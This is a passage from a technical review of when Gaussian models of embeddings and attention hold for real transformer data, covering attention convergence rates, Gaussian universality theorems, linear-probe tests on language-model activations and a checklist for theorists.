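where ℓ is the number of tokens and W is a matrix of independent Gaussian noise. For β = 1, the two parts have weights of 1 and 0.85.

The proof by Hayase and colleagues requires the tokens to be orthonormal, meaning that every token vector has length 1 and every pair is exactly perpendicular. The query matrix is XW_Q, where the rows of X are the tokens. When these rows are orthonormal, all entries of XW_Q are independent Gaussians, and the same is true of the keys. The proof can then replace X with the identity matrix, so the problem no longer depends on the tokens.

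Tokens in a narrow cone violate this condition. Suppose all tokens have length 1 and every pair has cosine c, so that each is a common part √c·u plus a part of its own. Each score then splits into four uncorrelated parts:

| Part of the score | Share of variance | c = 0.5 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all pairs | c² | 25% | 81% |
| Depends only on the query | c(1 − c) | 25% | 9% |
| Depends only on the key | c(1 − c) | 25% | 9% |
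| Depends on the pair | (1 − c)² | 25% | 1% |

Softmax cancels the first two parts because they are the same for every key a query is compared with. The remaining scores of two different queries have correlation c, compared with 0 for orthonormal tokens, so many queries give more weight to the same keys. The exponential turns the key-only part into a different scale factor for each column of the attention matrix, so a cone can change the whole distribution of singular values.

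Even isotropic Gaussian tokens are not orthonormal. With 768 tokens from N(0, I) in 768 dimensions, each pair is nearly perpendicular, but the many small cosines together spread the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix XXᵀ/d from about 0 to 4. Orthonormality would make them all 1. Assuming orthonormality also excludes any text with more tokens than dimensions.

Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Multi-Head Self-Attention*, extend the result to layers with several attention heads. The value and output weights no longer need to be Gaussian and may depend on the keys, but the tokens must still be orthogonal. Gaussian queries and keys are realistic for an untrained network, but training would change them. Hayase and Karakida expect their method to extend to general inputs but leave this to future work.

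### How many tokens attention needs

In *Token Sample Complexity of Attention*, Bohbot, Letrouit and colleagues (2026) study how quickly a fixed trained model's attention output converges as the text gets longer. They treat the n tokens as independent draws from a distribution and compare the output with its limit for infinitely many tokens. An ordinary average has an error proportional to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many tokens. Attention can converge more slowly because its exponential weights let a few tokens dominate.

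The speed depends on what Bohbot and colleagues call the attention horizon,

H = ‖Σ^(1/2) A Σ^(1/2)‖,

where Σ is the covariance of the tokens, A is the score matrix and the double bars denote the largest singular value. H is the largest score that two tokens can have if both lie within one standard deviation of the centre, measured relative to the shape of the cloud.

Unequal variance can therefore make attention stronger without any change in the weights. If A is 0.01 times the identity, an isotropic cloud with variance 1 in every direction has H = 0.01. The stretched cloud used earlier has the same total variance but a variance of 384 in one direction, which gives H = 3.84. If A mapped that direction to zero, H would be about 0.005.

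For Gaussian tokens, Bohbot and colleagues prove that the error of the average output is at most of order n^(−1/(2(1+H²))), apart from logarithmic factors. After whitening, a query at distance r from the centre has an error of up to about exp(H²r²/2)/√n, and the share of tokens beyond that distance is roughly exp(−r²/2). The bound comes from balancing these two quantities, which are equal when r² = ln n/(1 + H²).

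At H = 1 the exponent is 1/4, so halving the bound takes 2⁴ = 16 times as many tokens instead of 4. But the bound is loose, because it treats every query closer to the centre as having the error at distance r. Queries at distance r add their frequency times their error to the average error, which is about exp((H² − 1)r²/2)/√n. If H is below 1, this contribution is largest at the centre, so ordinary queries account for most of the average error, and it falls like 1/√n.

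In *Gaussian Self-Attention at Long Contexts*, Yang (2026) determines the exact worst-case exponent for Gaussian tokens in a fixed number of dimensions. It is the smaller of 1/2 and 1/(1 + H²), and a simple two-dimensional attention head attains it for every H. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many tokens at H = 1 and 16 times as many at H = √3.

| H | Bohbot and colleagues, Gaussian bound | Yang, exact worst case | Bohbot and colleagues, sub-Gaussian bound |
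|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 4 | 260,000 |
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.73 | 256 | 16 | 3 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 2 | 1,024 | 32 | 5 × 10⁷⁷ |

Each entry is the factor by which the number of tokens must grow to halve the error or its bound, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The two papers disagree about an upper bound, and Bohbot and colleagues also state a matching lower bound in one dimension, which contradicts Yang's theorem for every H above 0. Their simulations in four dimensions agreed well with the slower rate, but slopes fitted to a finite number of tokens include logarithmic factors, which may account for some of that agreement.

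The last column applies to sub-Gaussian tokens, which include all bounded embeddings, and uses the exponent 1/(2(1 + 32H²)). In this bound, Σ changes from the covariance to a matrix that controls the tails, and that matrix can be much larger. If all we know about BERT's vectors is that their length is at most √768, we can take Σ = 768·I. A score matrix with H = 1 for standard Gaussian tokens would then have H = 768, and the exponent would be about 0.00000003. The theorem holds for real embeddings, but it gives no useful rate without better information about their tails.

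### Unequal variance and whitening

Yang handles unequal variance by whitening the tokens. The scores and outputs stay the same if A is replaced by Σ^(1/2)AΣ^(1/2) and V by VΣ^(1/2). Any result for isotropic Gaussian tokens therefore applies exactly to centred Gaussian tokens with any fixed covariance, but not to real embeddings, because whitening doesn't make them Gaussian.

The transformation moves the inequality from the tokens into the score matrix. This matters when attention is so strong that each query effectively selects one token. If only one direction affects the scores, positive queries select the token at one end of the cloud and negative queries select the token at the other. If the value being read is independent of the scores and has mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is the average of two values, so its variance is 1/2 however long the text is. With a causal mask, where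 each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the variance is 1/4 because the most extreme token so far keeps changing.

When r directions have comparable effects on the scores, different queries select different tokens, and the variance of the average falls like (ln n)^(−(r−1)/2). A second direction contributes to this decrease only if its strength relative to the first, multiplied by √(2 ln n), is large. For a million tokens, √(2 ln n) is only 5.3, so a cloud with one dominant direction can behave almost as if it had no others.

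The expected squared errors in this analysis are the same for any independent values with mean 0 and variance 1, Gaussian or not, provided the values are also independent of the scores. The distribution of the error, however, depends on the distribution of the values. If the values are coin flips worth +1 or −1, the two selected values agree half the time, giving a squared average of 1, and otherwise they nearly cancel.

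Yang also tested the theory on Qwen2.5-0.5B by storing the values of earlier tokens with different numbers of bits. The analysis suggests that keys selected by many queries matter more when outputs are averaged. Ranking tokens this way changed accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage by −0.17 points (95 per cent interval −0.60 to 0.27), so it gave no measurable benefit over a simpler ranking.

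### Attention at its most extreme

Bohbot and colleagues also study what happens as H grows without limit, using tokens from a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each positive token selects the largest token in the sample, M⁺, and each negative token selects the smallest, M⁻. With infinitely many tokens at any fixed H, the average output is 0. The error for n tokens follows in four steps:

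1. If a share p of the tokens is positive, the average output is pM⁺ + (1 − p)M⁻, which equals (M⁺ + M⁻)/2 + (p − ½)(M⁺ − M⁻).
2. The second part is small. For 10,000 tokens, p typically differs from ½ by 0.005 and M⁺ − M⁻ is about 7.7σ, so their product is about 0.04σ. It shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n.
3. The maximum is approximately a + bG⁺ and the minimum −a − bG⁻, with b = σ/√(2 ln n). Symmetry makes a the same for both. G⁺ and G⁻ are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, which describes random variation in the maximum of a large Gaussian sample.
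4. In (M⁺ + M⁻)/2, the large terms a and −a cancel and leave b(G⁺ − G⁻)/2. The average absolute value of G⁺ − G⁻ is ln 4.

The average error is therefore ln(4)·σ/(2√(2 ln n)), or 0.16σ for 10,000 tokens and 0.13σ for a million. Halving the error at 10,000 tokens would take 10¹⁶ tokens.

Bohbot and colleagues note that the embeddings of BigBird, a BERT-like model for long texts, don't show this very slow convergence. They suggest that skewness, kurtosis, anisotropy or dependence disrupts the cancellation, but they did not test this interpretation.

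The cancellation fails, for example, when tokens follow a triangular distribution whose density falls linearly from its peak at −1.41 to zero at 2.83. This distribution has mean 0, variance 1 and skewness 0.57. Four ninths of the tokens are positive and select a maximum near 2.83, while five ninths are negative and select a minimum near −1.41. The average output therefore approaches (4/9) × 2.83 − (5/9) × 1.41, or about 0.47, instead of 0. The table compares this result with those for other distributions that have mean 0 and variance 1.

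| Token distribution | Average size of the mean output, 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| Triangular | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Gaussian | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Laplace | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Exponential, centred | 2.6 | 4.3 |

Skewness determines whether the two ends of the distribution cancel, but the tails determine whether the output settles and how fast. The triangular and exponential distributions are both skewed, but the output settles quickly for the triangular because its values are bounded, and never settles for the exponential. High kurtosis is not a convincing explanation either, since the Laplace distribution is symmetric but does worse than the Gaussian.

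Anisotropy can disrupt the cancellation if the tokens share a nonzero mean, but unequal variance alone can't, because every centred Gaussian cloud is symmetric. If the tokens have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, 84 per cent of them are positive and select the maximum. The average output is then about 3.6 for 10,000 tokens and grows as more tokens are added.

Two simpler explanations are also possible. Real embeddings are bounded, so their extremes can't keep growing. Real attention heads also have a finite horizon, so they may never reach this regime. Measuring BigBird's mean output as the score strength increases, before and after making the embeddings symmetric, would help distinguish the explanations.

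Bohbot and colleagues add a counterexample with power-law tails, where the density is proportional to (1 + |x|)^(−k) for some k of at least 4. The extremes grow like n^(1/(k−1)), so for k = 4 they become ten times larger when n grows a thousandfold. The random difference between the two ends grows with them, and the average output does not converge. They conclude that hardmax attention requires sub-Gaussian tokens, but the counterexample shows only that the tails can't be too heavy. A density proportional to exp(−|x|^1.5) has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and the error still shrinks, though slowly, like (ln n)^(−1/3).

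### Tests on BigBird and BERT

To test their rates on real embeddings, Bohbot and colleagues passed about 500,000 tokens at a time through BigBird-RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers and 768 coordinates. The texts came from news articles and from Wikipedia in English, German and Chinese. They treated the output for all the tokens as the limit, drew random samples of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, and measured how fast the error in the mean output fell as the sample size grew. They repeated each measurement 500 times.

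The error fell more slowly than 1/√n, and layers with a larger H generally converged more slowly. The same pattern appeared in BERT and in samples that combined tokens near each query with random tokens from elsewhere, which is closer to how BigBird limits attention.

These results support a link between H and the speed of convergence, but they don't confirm the Gaussian formula. Layers differ in many ways besides H, and the sample size varied only threefold. When H is below 1, Yang's theorem gives a rate of 1/√n for Gaussian tokens, so a slower rate would need another explanation.

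Attention sinks could be one explanation. In a random sample of 3,000 tokens from 500,000, each token has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being included. If a head normally puts much of its weight on one special token, most samples will leave that token out and change the output substantially. The text was also about 120 times longer than BigBird's usual limit of 4,096 tokens, which Bohbot and colleagues extended by rescaling the positions.

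They also tested whether the errors matter for a practical task by fine-tuning BigBird to sort scientific papers into 11 categories, then letting each query attend to only a random sample of tokens. Accuracy on 2,400 test papers was 86.4 per cent with full attention and 84.5 per cent with 1,101 tokens per query, about a quarter of the total. Increasing the sample to 2,124 tokens added only 0.7 points. The error in the model's category scores fell as n^(−0.37), and papers with a larger horizon recovered their full accuracy more slowly.

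In all the experiments with uniform sampling, the sampled tokens are independent, even though the tokens of the original text are not. These experiments therefore test how the shape of the distribution affects attention, but not what happens when a text gets longer and its new tokens depend on the earlier ones.

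## When Gaussian predictions hold for non-Gaussian data

A formula derived for Gaussian embeddings can also be accurate for real ones. For example, a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates, so its errors depend only on the distribution of that sum. If the sum is close to Gaussian, the distributions of the individual coordinates hardly matter. Attention scores are also weighted sums once the query is fixed. Such a sum is called a projection because it measures a vector's position along one direction.

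### Why most projections look Gaussian

Diaconis and Freedman explained in 1984 why most projections of high-dimensional data look Gaussian. Their result requires most vectors to have nearly the same length and most pairs to be nearly perpendicular. Along a random direction, the vectors' projections then behave almost like independent draws from one Gaussian, so their histogram is bell-shaped.

A narrow cone violates the second condition, but subtracting the mean usually fixes this. Unequal vector lengths are a harder problem because they make the projections follow a mixture of Gaussians with different widths, which has heavier tails than a single Gaussian. *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the lengths of BERT's word embeddings on Wikipedia text are mostly between 0.5 and 2.0, with many longer outliers in short texts. If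 half of the vectors had length 0.5 and half had length 2.0, a typical projection would have a kurtosis of about 5.3.

For independent coordinates, there is an exact formula for the tails. Let κᵢ be the excess kurtosis of coordinate i, and let pᵢ be the share of the sum's variance that comes from that coordinate. Then

excess kurtosis of the sum = Σ pᵢ²κᵢ.

Squaring the shares makes small contributions negligible. Three sums of 768 coordinates illustrate this:

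| Coordinates | Excess kurtosis of the sum |
|---|---|
| Each has excess kurtosis 10 and an equal share of the variance | 0.013 |
| The same, but one coordinate supplies half the variance | 2.5 |
| Standard Gaussian, but one coordinate is 1,000 at one token in a thousand | about 320 |

The argument therefore fails when outliers account for a large share of the variance. A coordinate with an excess kurtosis of 1,000 but only 1/768 of the variance would add less than 0.002. An outlier dimension with a large mean but ordinary variance causes no problem once the embeddings are centred.

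In practice, a single direction can hold a large share of the variance. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured activations at layer 25 of a language model on nine tasks. After the direction that best separated true from false statements was removed, the strongest remaining direction held 27 per cent of the variance on average and 43 per cent at most. If a component with an excess kurtosis of 10 supplied those shares of a sum's variance, it would add 0.7 to the sum's excess kurtosis at the average share and 1.8 at the largest.

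The formula fails when coordinates depend on one another. In the shared-scale cloud, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of 0.75, and so does every weighted sum, however many coordinates it includes.

Network layers also compute weighted sums, which can remove non-Gaussian structure. Applying ReLU to a Gaussian value gives an excess kurtosis of about 2.4, but an equally weighted sum of 3,072 such independent values has an excess kurtosis of only 0.0008. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) argues that residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running sum, work against this averaging because extreme values already in the sum carry over to the next layer and can accumulate.

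### Gaussian universality

A learning method has Gaussian universality if its error on the actual data equals its error on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. Theorems about this property usually apply in the limit where the number of training examples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion.

Goldt and colleagues and, separately, Hu and Lu proved that Gaussian predictions hold for random features, which are the outputs of a fixed layer with random weights and a nonlinear function. Montanari and Saeed (2022), in *Universality of empirical risk minimization*, give a more general condition, which is that the data's projection onto the trained weights must be close to Gaussian. In their simulations with random features and with neural tangent features (the gradients of a network's output with respect to its weights), errors agreed closely with those for matched Gaussian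 data.

This condition is stricter than it may appear. Diaconis and Freedman's result covers most directions, but training does not choose a direction at random, so a learned direction may be one of the exceptions.

Gaussian predictions of squared error require weaker assumptions. Suppose the true answer is a linear function of x plus independent noise. Once training has fixed the weights, the expected squared error on new data depends on the distribution of x only through its mean and covariance. The weights depend on the sample covariance, which behaves much as it would for Gaussian data if the whitened vectors have nearly equal lengths and other quadratic functions of x meet similar conditions.

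*Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yaakoubi, Louart and colleagues, 2026) tests a case with 50 training examples and 30 independent coordinates, each with a two-peaked distribution. With a squared-error loss, matched Gaussian data predicted the test error correctly, even though the model's scores were visibly non-Gaussian. Mixing some absolute error into the loss made the prediction fail.

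Universality also extends to mixtures, where each class has its own Gaussian. Seddik and colleagues showed in 2020 that network representations of artificially generated images behave like Gaussian mixtures in certain high-dimensional calculations. Their argument applies to images that a smooth network generates from Gaussian noise. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the argument doesn't transfer directly to language models.

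Gerace and colleagues proved that with completely random labels, a mixture gives the same training loss as a single Gaussian. *Universality laws for Gaussian mixtures in generalized linear models* (Dandi et al., 2023) shows that when labels depend on the class, only the mean and covariance of each class matter, provided the trained model's scores are Gaussian within each class. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (Mai and Liao, 2024) points out that knowing the data distribution isn't enough to confirm this condition, because the scores also depend on the trained weights.

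Some theories of attention use universality to relax their assumptions. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) models a vocabulary as two classes of vectors, each with a common centre and isotropic Gaussian noise. The paper states that its results extend to other noise if each coordinate has mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded fourth moment. The standard theorems behind this claim also need independent coordinates. The bound on the fourth moment must hold as the dimension grows, so the result gives little assurance for a coordinate whose kurtosis is in the hundreds because of a massive activation.

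Universality for one set of features is not evidence that the inputs are Gaussian. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (2025) assumes both universality and Gaussian inputs, and treats them as separate assumptions. Universality can fail even for random features. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (2025) describes such a failure when the number of features and the number of examples both grow with the square of the input dimension.

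### When labels follow the clusters

*Are Gaussian data all you need?* (Pesce, Krzakala and colleagues, 2023) examines when a single Gaussian can replace a mixture of Gaussian clusters. In its setting, each label depends on the projection of the input onto a hidden direction, plus noise. If that direction is unrelated to the cluster centres and all clusters have the same covariance, linear models trained with squared or logistic loss have the same errors on the mixture as on a single Gaussian. The error formulas come from the replica method, so they are not fully rigorous.

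Pesce and colleagues tested the predictions on three image collections, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, after replacing the real labels with labels generated from a random direction. When they first passed the images through random features, both training and test errors matched the Gaussian predictions. With raw CIFAR-10 images, the training error of a least-squares model still matched, but its test error clearly did not. They suggest that clusters with unequal covariances cause the mismatch.

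Text embeddings probably have unequal covariances too, since frequent tokens vary more around their means than rare tokens do. Real labels are also usually related to the clusters. For instance, a text's topic label may largely determine its cluster.

In a simulation with two clusters in 500 dimensions, Pesce and colleagues found that even a small correlation between the hidden direction and the cluster centres changed the errors. But for squared error, they compared the mixture with a Gaussian that has identity covariance, which leaves out the variance between the clusters. A Gaussian with the mixture's full covariance would give the same error in the limit. For logistic loss, matching the covariance is generally not enough, because the projection still has two peaks.

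Mai and Liao consider non-Gaussian classes in which each vector is a sum of independent factors. A few informative factors have a different mean in each class, and the rest are noise. They prove that training and test performance match the Gaussian prediction if and only if the informative factors are Gaussian within each class. The noise factors can have almost any symmetric shape with a bounded fourth moment.

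One informative factor is enough to see why. Suppose that its mean is √2 in one class and −√2 in the other, with variance 1 in both, and that a classifier uses its sign:

| Shape within each class | Errors |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0% |
| Laplace | 6.8% |
| Gaussian | 7.9% |
| Uniform | 9.2% |

All four cases have the same class means and covariances. Mai and Liao show that training with squared error gives an equivalent classifier in every case, because squared error can't adapt to the shape of the informative factors' distributions. The test errors still differ because the new examples come from distributions with different shapes. In one experiment with 800 examples and 200 dimensions, logistic loss beat squared error when one informative factor took two equally likely values, but not on the matched Gaussian data.

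For embeddings, the relevant measurement is therefore the distribution of each class along the informative direction. Turazza et al. and Haider et al. found that the average coordinate is fairly close to Gaussian within a class. They did not measure the distribution along the direction a trained classifier would use, which could be among the least Gaussian.

Clusters can also change what attention computes. For infinitely many Gaussian tokens, softmax attention reduces to a linear map. Gabet, Boursier and Boyer (2026), in *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures*, show that a mixture restores its ability to select different tokens for different queries. For example, suppose that one-dimensional tokens form two equal clusters centred at 0.9 and −0.9, each with variance 0.19. Their overall mean is 0 and their variance is 1. If t is the query multiplied by the score strength, the attention output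 is

0.19t + 0.9 tanh(0.9t).

The second term moves the output towards the cluster on the query's side. At t = 0.5, the output is 0.47, close to the Gaussian prediction of 0.5. At t = 3, it is 1.46, well below the Gaussian prediction of 3.

### When vectors vary in scale

Universality can fail even for squared error when one random scale multiplies every coordinate of a vector. Mai and Liao describe work by El Karoui on regression with vectors of the form x = a·u, where a is a random scale and u has independent coordinates. The error depends on the distribution of a but not on the shape of the distribution of u's coordinates. Adomaityte and colleagues found a similar dependence when classifying a mixture whose variance is random.

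Non-Gaussian data can increase the error of ordinary least squares even when the covariance stays the same. With 1,536 independent Gaussian examples in 768 dimensions and noise variance Δ, the expected squared error on new data is about 2Δ. If each vector instead has a random squared scale of a or b with equal probability, where a + b = 2, the covariance is unchanged, but the error becomes Δ(1 + 1/√(ab)) in the high-dimensional limit.

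| Squared scales | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1 for every vector | 2Δ |
| 0.5 or 1.5 | 2.15Δ |
| 0.1 or 1.9 | 3.3Δ |

The middle row shows the shared-scale cloud, whose two scales are close to the relative variances of "once" and "winked" in BERT. A difference of that size would raise the error by only about 8 per cent. Hidden states with massive activations could differ far more in scale. A theory can allow for this by treating the data as Gaussian for each value of the scale and then averaging over the scales.

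### Why training favours non-Gaussian directions

Training tends to choose directions that separate the classes, and these are often the directions in which the data are least Gaussian. Yaakoubi and colleagues describe the resulting score as

θ̂ᵀx ≈ μ\*ᵀx + α\*z,

where θ̂ is the vector of trained weights and μ\* is its average over possible training sets. The second term is independent Gaussian noise caused by having a limited number of examples. The score is Gaussian only if the projection onto μ\* is Gaussian. More training data usually reduces the noise, so a non-Gaussian projection can become more visible as the classifier improves.

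Part of the derivation relies on an unproved conjecture, but a test on MNIST images supports the conclusion. A Gaussian with the right mean and variance did not match the distribution of scores within each class, and it gave the wrong test error.

Training the features themselves can also make Gaussian predictions fail. Pesce and colleagues cite work by Ba and colleagues on networks that start with random features, in which the predictions hold after a few steps of training but fail after many.

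In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) studied a related change in language models, asking whether they first learn simple relationships between tokens, such as which pairs tend to occur together, and only later learn relationships among many tokens.

To test this, they made altered copies, or clones, of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each clone came from an attention model that could represent interactions only up to a fixed order, which was 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 for a model with n layers. They started with 620 test passages and repeatedly replaced tokens according to the model's predictions. They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT-style model on the original stories and measured its loss on each clone.

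| Layers in the model that made the clone | Highest order of interaction | When loss on the clone levelled off |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | about 10,000 steps |
| 4 | 9 | about 30,000 steps |
| 6 | 33 | still falling at 100,000 steps |

Early in training, the losses on all the clones fell together. A small GPT model showed the same sequence, and its loss on the low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps. The BERT-style model behaved similarly on Wikipedia text.

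In a simplified calculation, Rende and colleagues represent each token by one number and train two attention layers to predict a missing token from the others. With Gaussian data, the best prediction is linear and depends only on covariances. The second layer learns this prediction by itself, and even a tiny penalty on the weights drives the first layer's weights to zero. If the data have third-order correlations, that solution can become unstable, and the first layer then starts to learn too.

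The results suggest that theories based on pairwise statistics may describe early training better than late training. But the experiments on text concern interactions between tokens, not the distribution of embedding coordinates. Even the simplest clone includes interactions among three tokens, so the experiments don't isolate the pairwise stage. Rende and colleagues also note that their sampling method may leave unwanted correlations in the clones.

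### A test on language-model activations

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) ran the closest recent test on language models in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*. They trained linear classifiers, or probes, on activations from Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied each probe to other datasets. The 24 datasets covered truthfulness, gender and general language tasks.

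They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random example from the positive class scores higher than one from the negative class. If the scores are Gaussian within each class, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where s is the difference between the class means divided by the typical standard deviation within a class, and Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. This prediction has no adjustable parameters, and it closely followed the measured values.

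The scores themselves were mostly near-Gaussian. Skewness was within 0.5 of zero in 73 per cent of cases, and excess kurtosis was within 1 of zero in 79 per cent. Most of the very high kurtosis values came from a dataset of sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear.

Two features of the study make it easier for Gaussian predictions to match the results. First, it measured AUROC, which is not very sensitive to the shape of the score distribution. For s = 2, AUROC is 0.92 with Gaussian scores and 0.93 with Laplace scores, and for s = 1 it is 0.76 and 0.79. Second, the study averaged activations over all tokens in a response, which makes them more Gaussian. Averaging 20 independent tokens would reduce an excess kurtosis of 10 to 0.5. The results therefore support using Gaussian formulas to rank whole responses with linear probes, but they are weaker evidence for single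 tokens or for probabilities far in the tails.

Ying and colleagues needed the covariance to predict how well a probe would transfer to a new dataset. They compared the probe with one trained on the new dataset. The cosine between the two, weighted by the new data's covariance, explained at least 93 per cent of the variation in AUROC in every condition, while the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6 per cent. Correlations between coordinates mattered too, because on the general language tasks a cosine weighted only by the variances of single coordinates explained almost nothing.

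This study tests the distribution of scores, which is only one part of universality. No published study appears to have trained the same model on language-model embeddings and on Gaussian vectors with matching means and covariances, then compared the errors.

### Checks before using a Gaussian formula

A theorist with a set of embeddings could run these checks:

1. Identify what the proof uses. A result for squared error may need only means, covariances and nearly constant lengths after whitening. A result with exponentials, such as the attention rates of Bohbot and colleagues, also depends on the tails.
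2. Collect the right vectors. Use the layer and normalisation that the formula describes, and take one token from each text if the proof assumes independent examples. Run the checks with and without special tokens.
3. Subtract the mean and compute each principal component's share of the variance. If a few components dominate, measure their skewness and kurtosis separately.
4. Project the vectors onto many random directions. With 10,000 independent vectors, the kurtosis of a Gaussian projection varies by only about 0.05 by chance. Large excess kurtosis in most directions suggests outliers or a shared scale.
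5. Check the squared lengths after whitening. *Semantic Volume* (2025) does this for text embeddings after reducing their dimension, and compares the results with the chi-squared distribution expected for Gaussian data. About 90 per cent of its query embeddings and 71 per cent of its answer embeddings passed its threshold. In high dimensions, it is safer to compare with simulated Gaussian vectors. If 10,000 vectors determine the covariance in 768 dimensions, the squared lengths of new Gaussian vectors will average about 832 instead of 768.
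6. Train the model and examine its scores on new examples, separately for each class. Random directions can all look Gaussian while the trained direction does not.
7. If the formula contains exponentials, compute their average directly at the score strength the model uses. Compare it with the Gaussian value, and check whether a few tokens supply most of the total.
8. Replace the embeddings with Gaussian vectors and compare training and test errors. Keep the rule that generates the labels the same where it is known. For class labels, give each class its own Gaussian with the matching mean and covariance.

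If a single Gaussian fails the last check and a separate Gaussian for each class passes it, differences between the classes explain the failure. If both fail, one can test for a shared scale by multiplying the Gaussian vectors by scales estimated from the real data. The comparison should cover several training-set sizes, because the noise in a model trained on few examples can hide a non-Gaussian projection.
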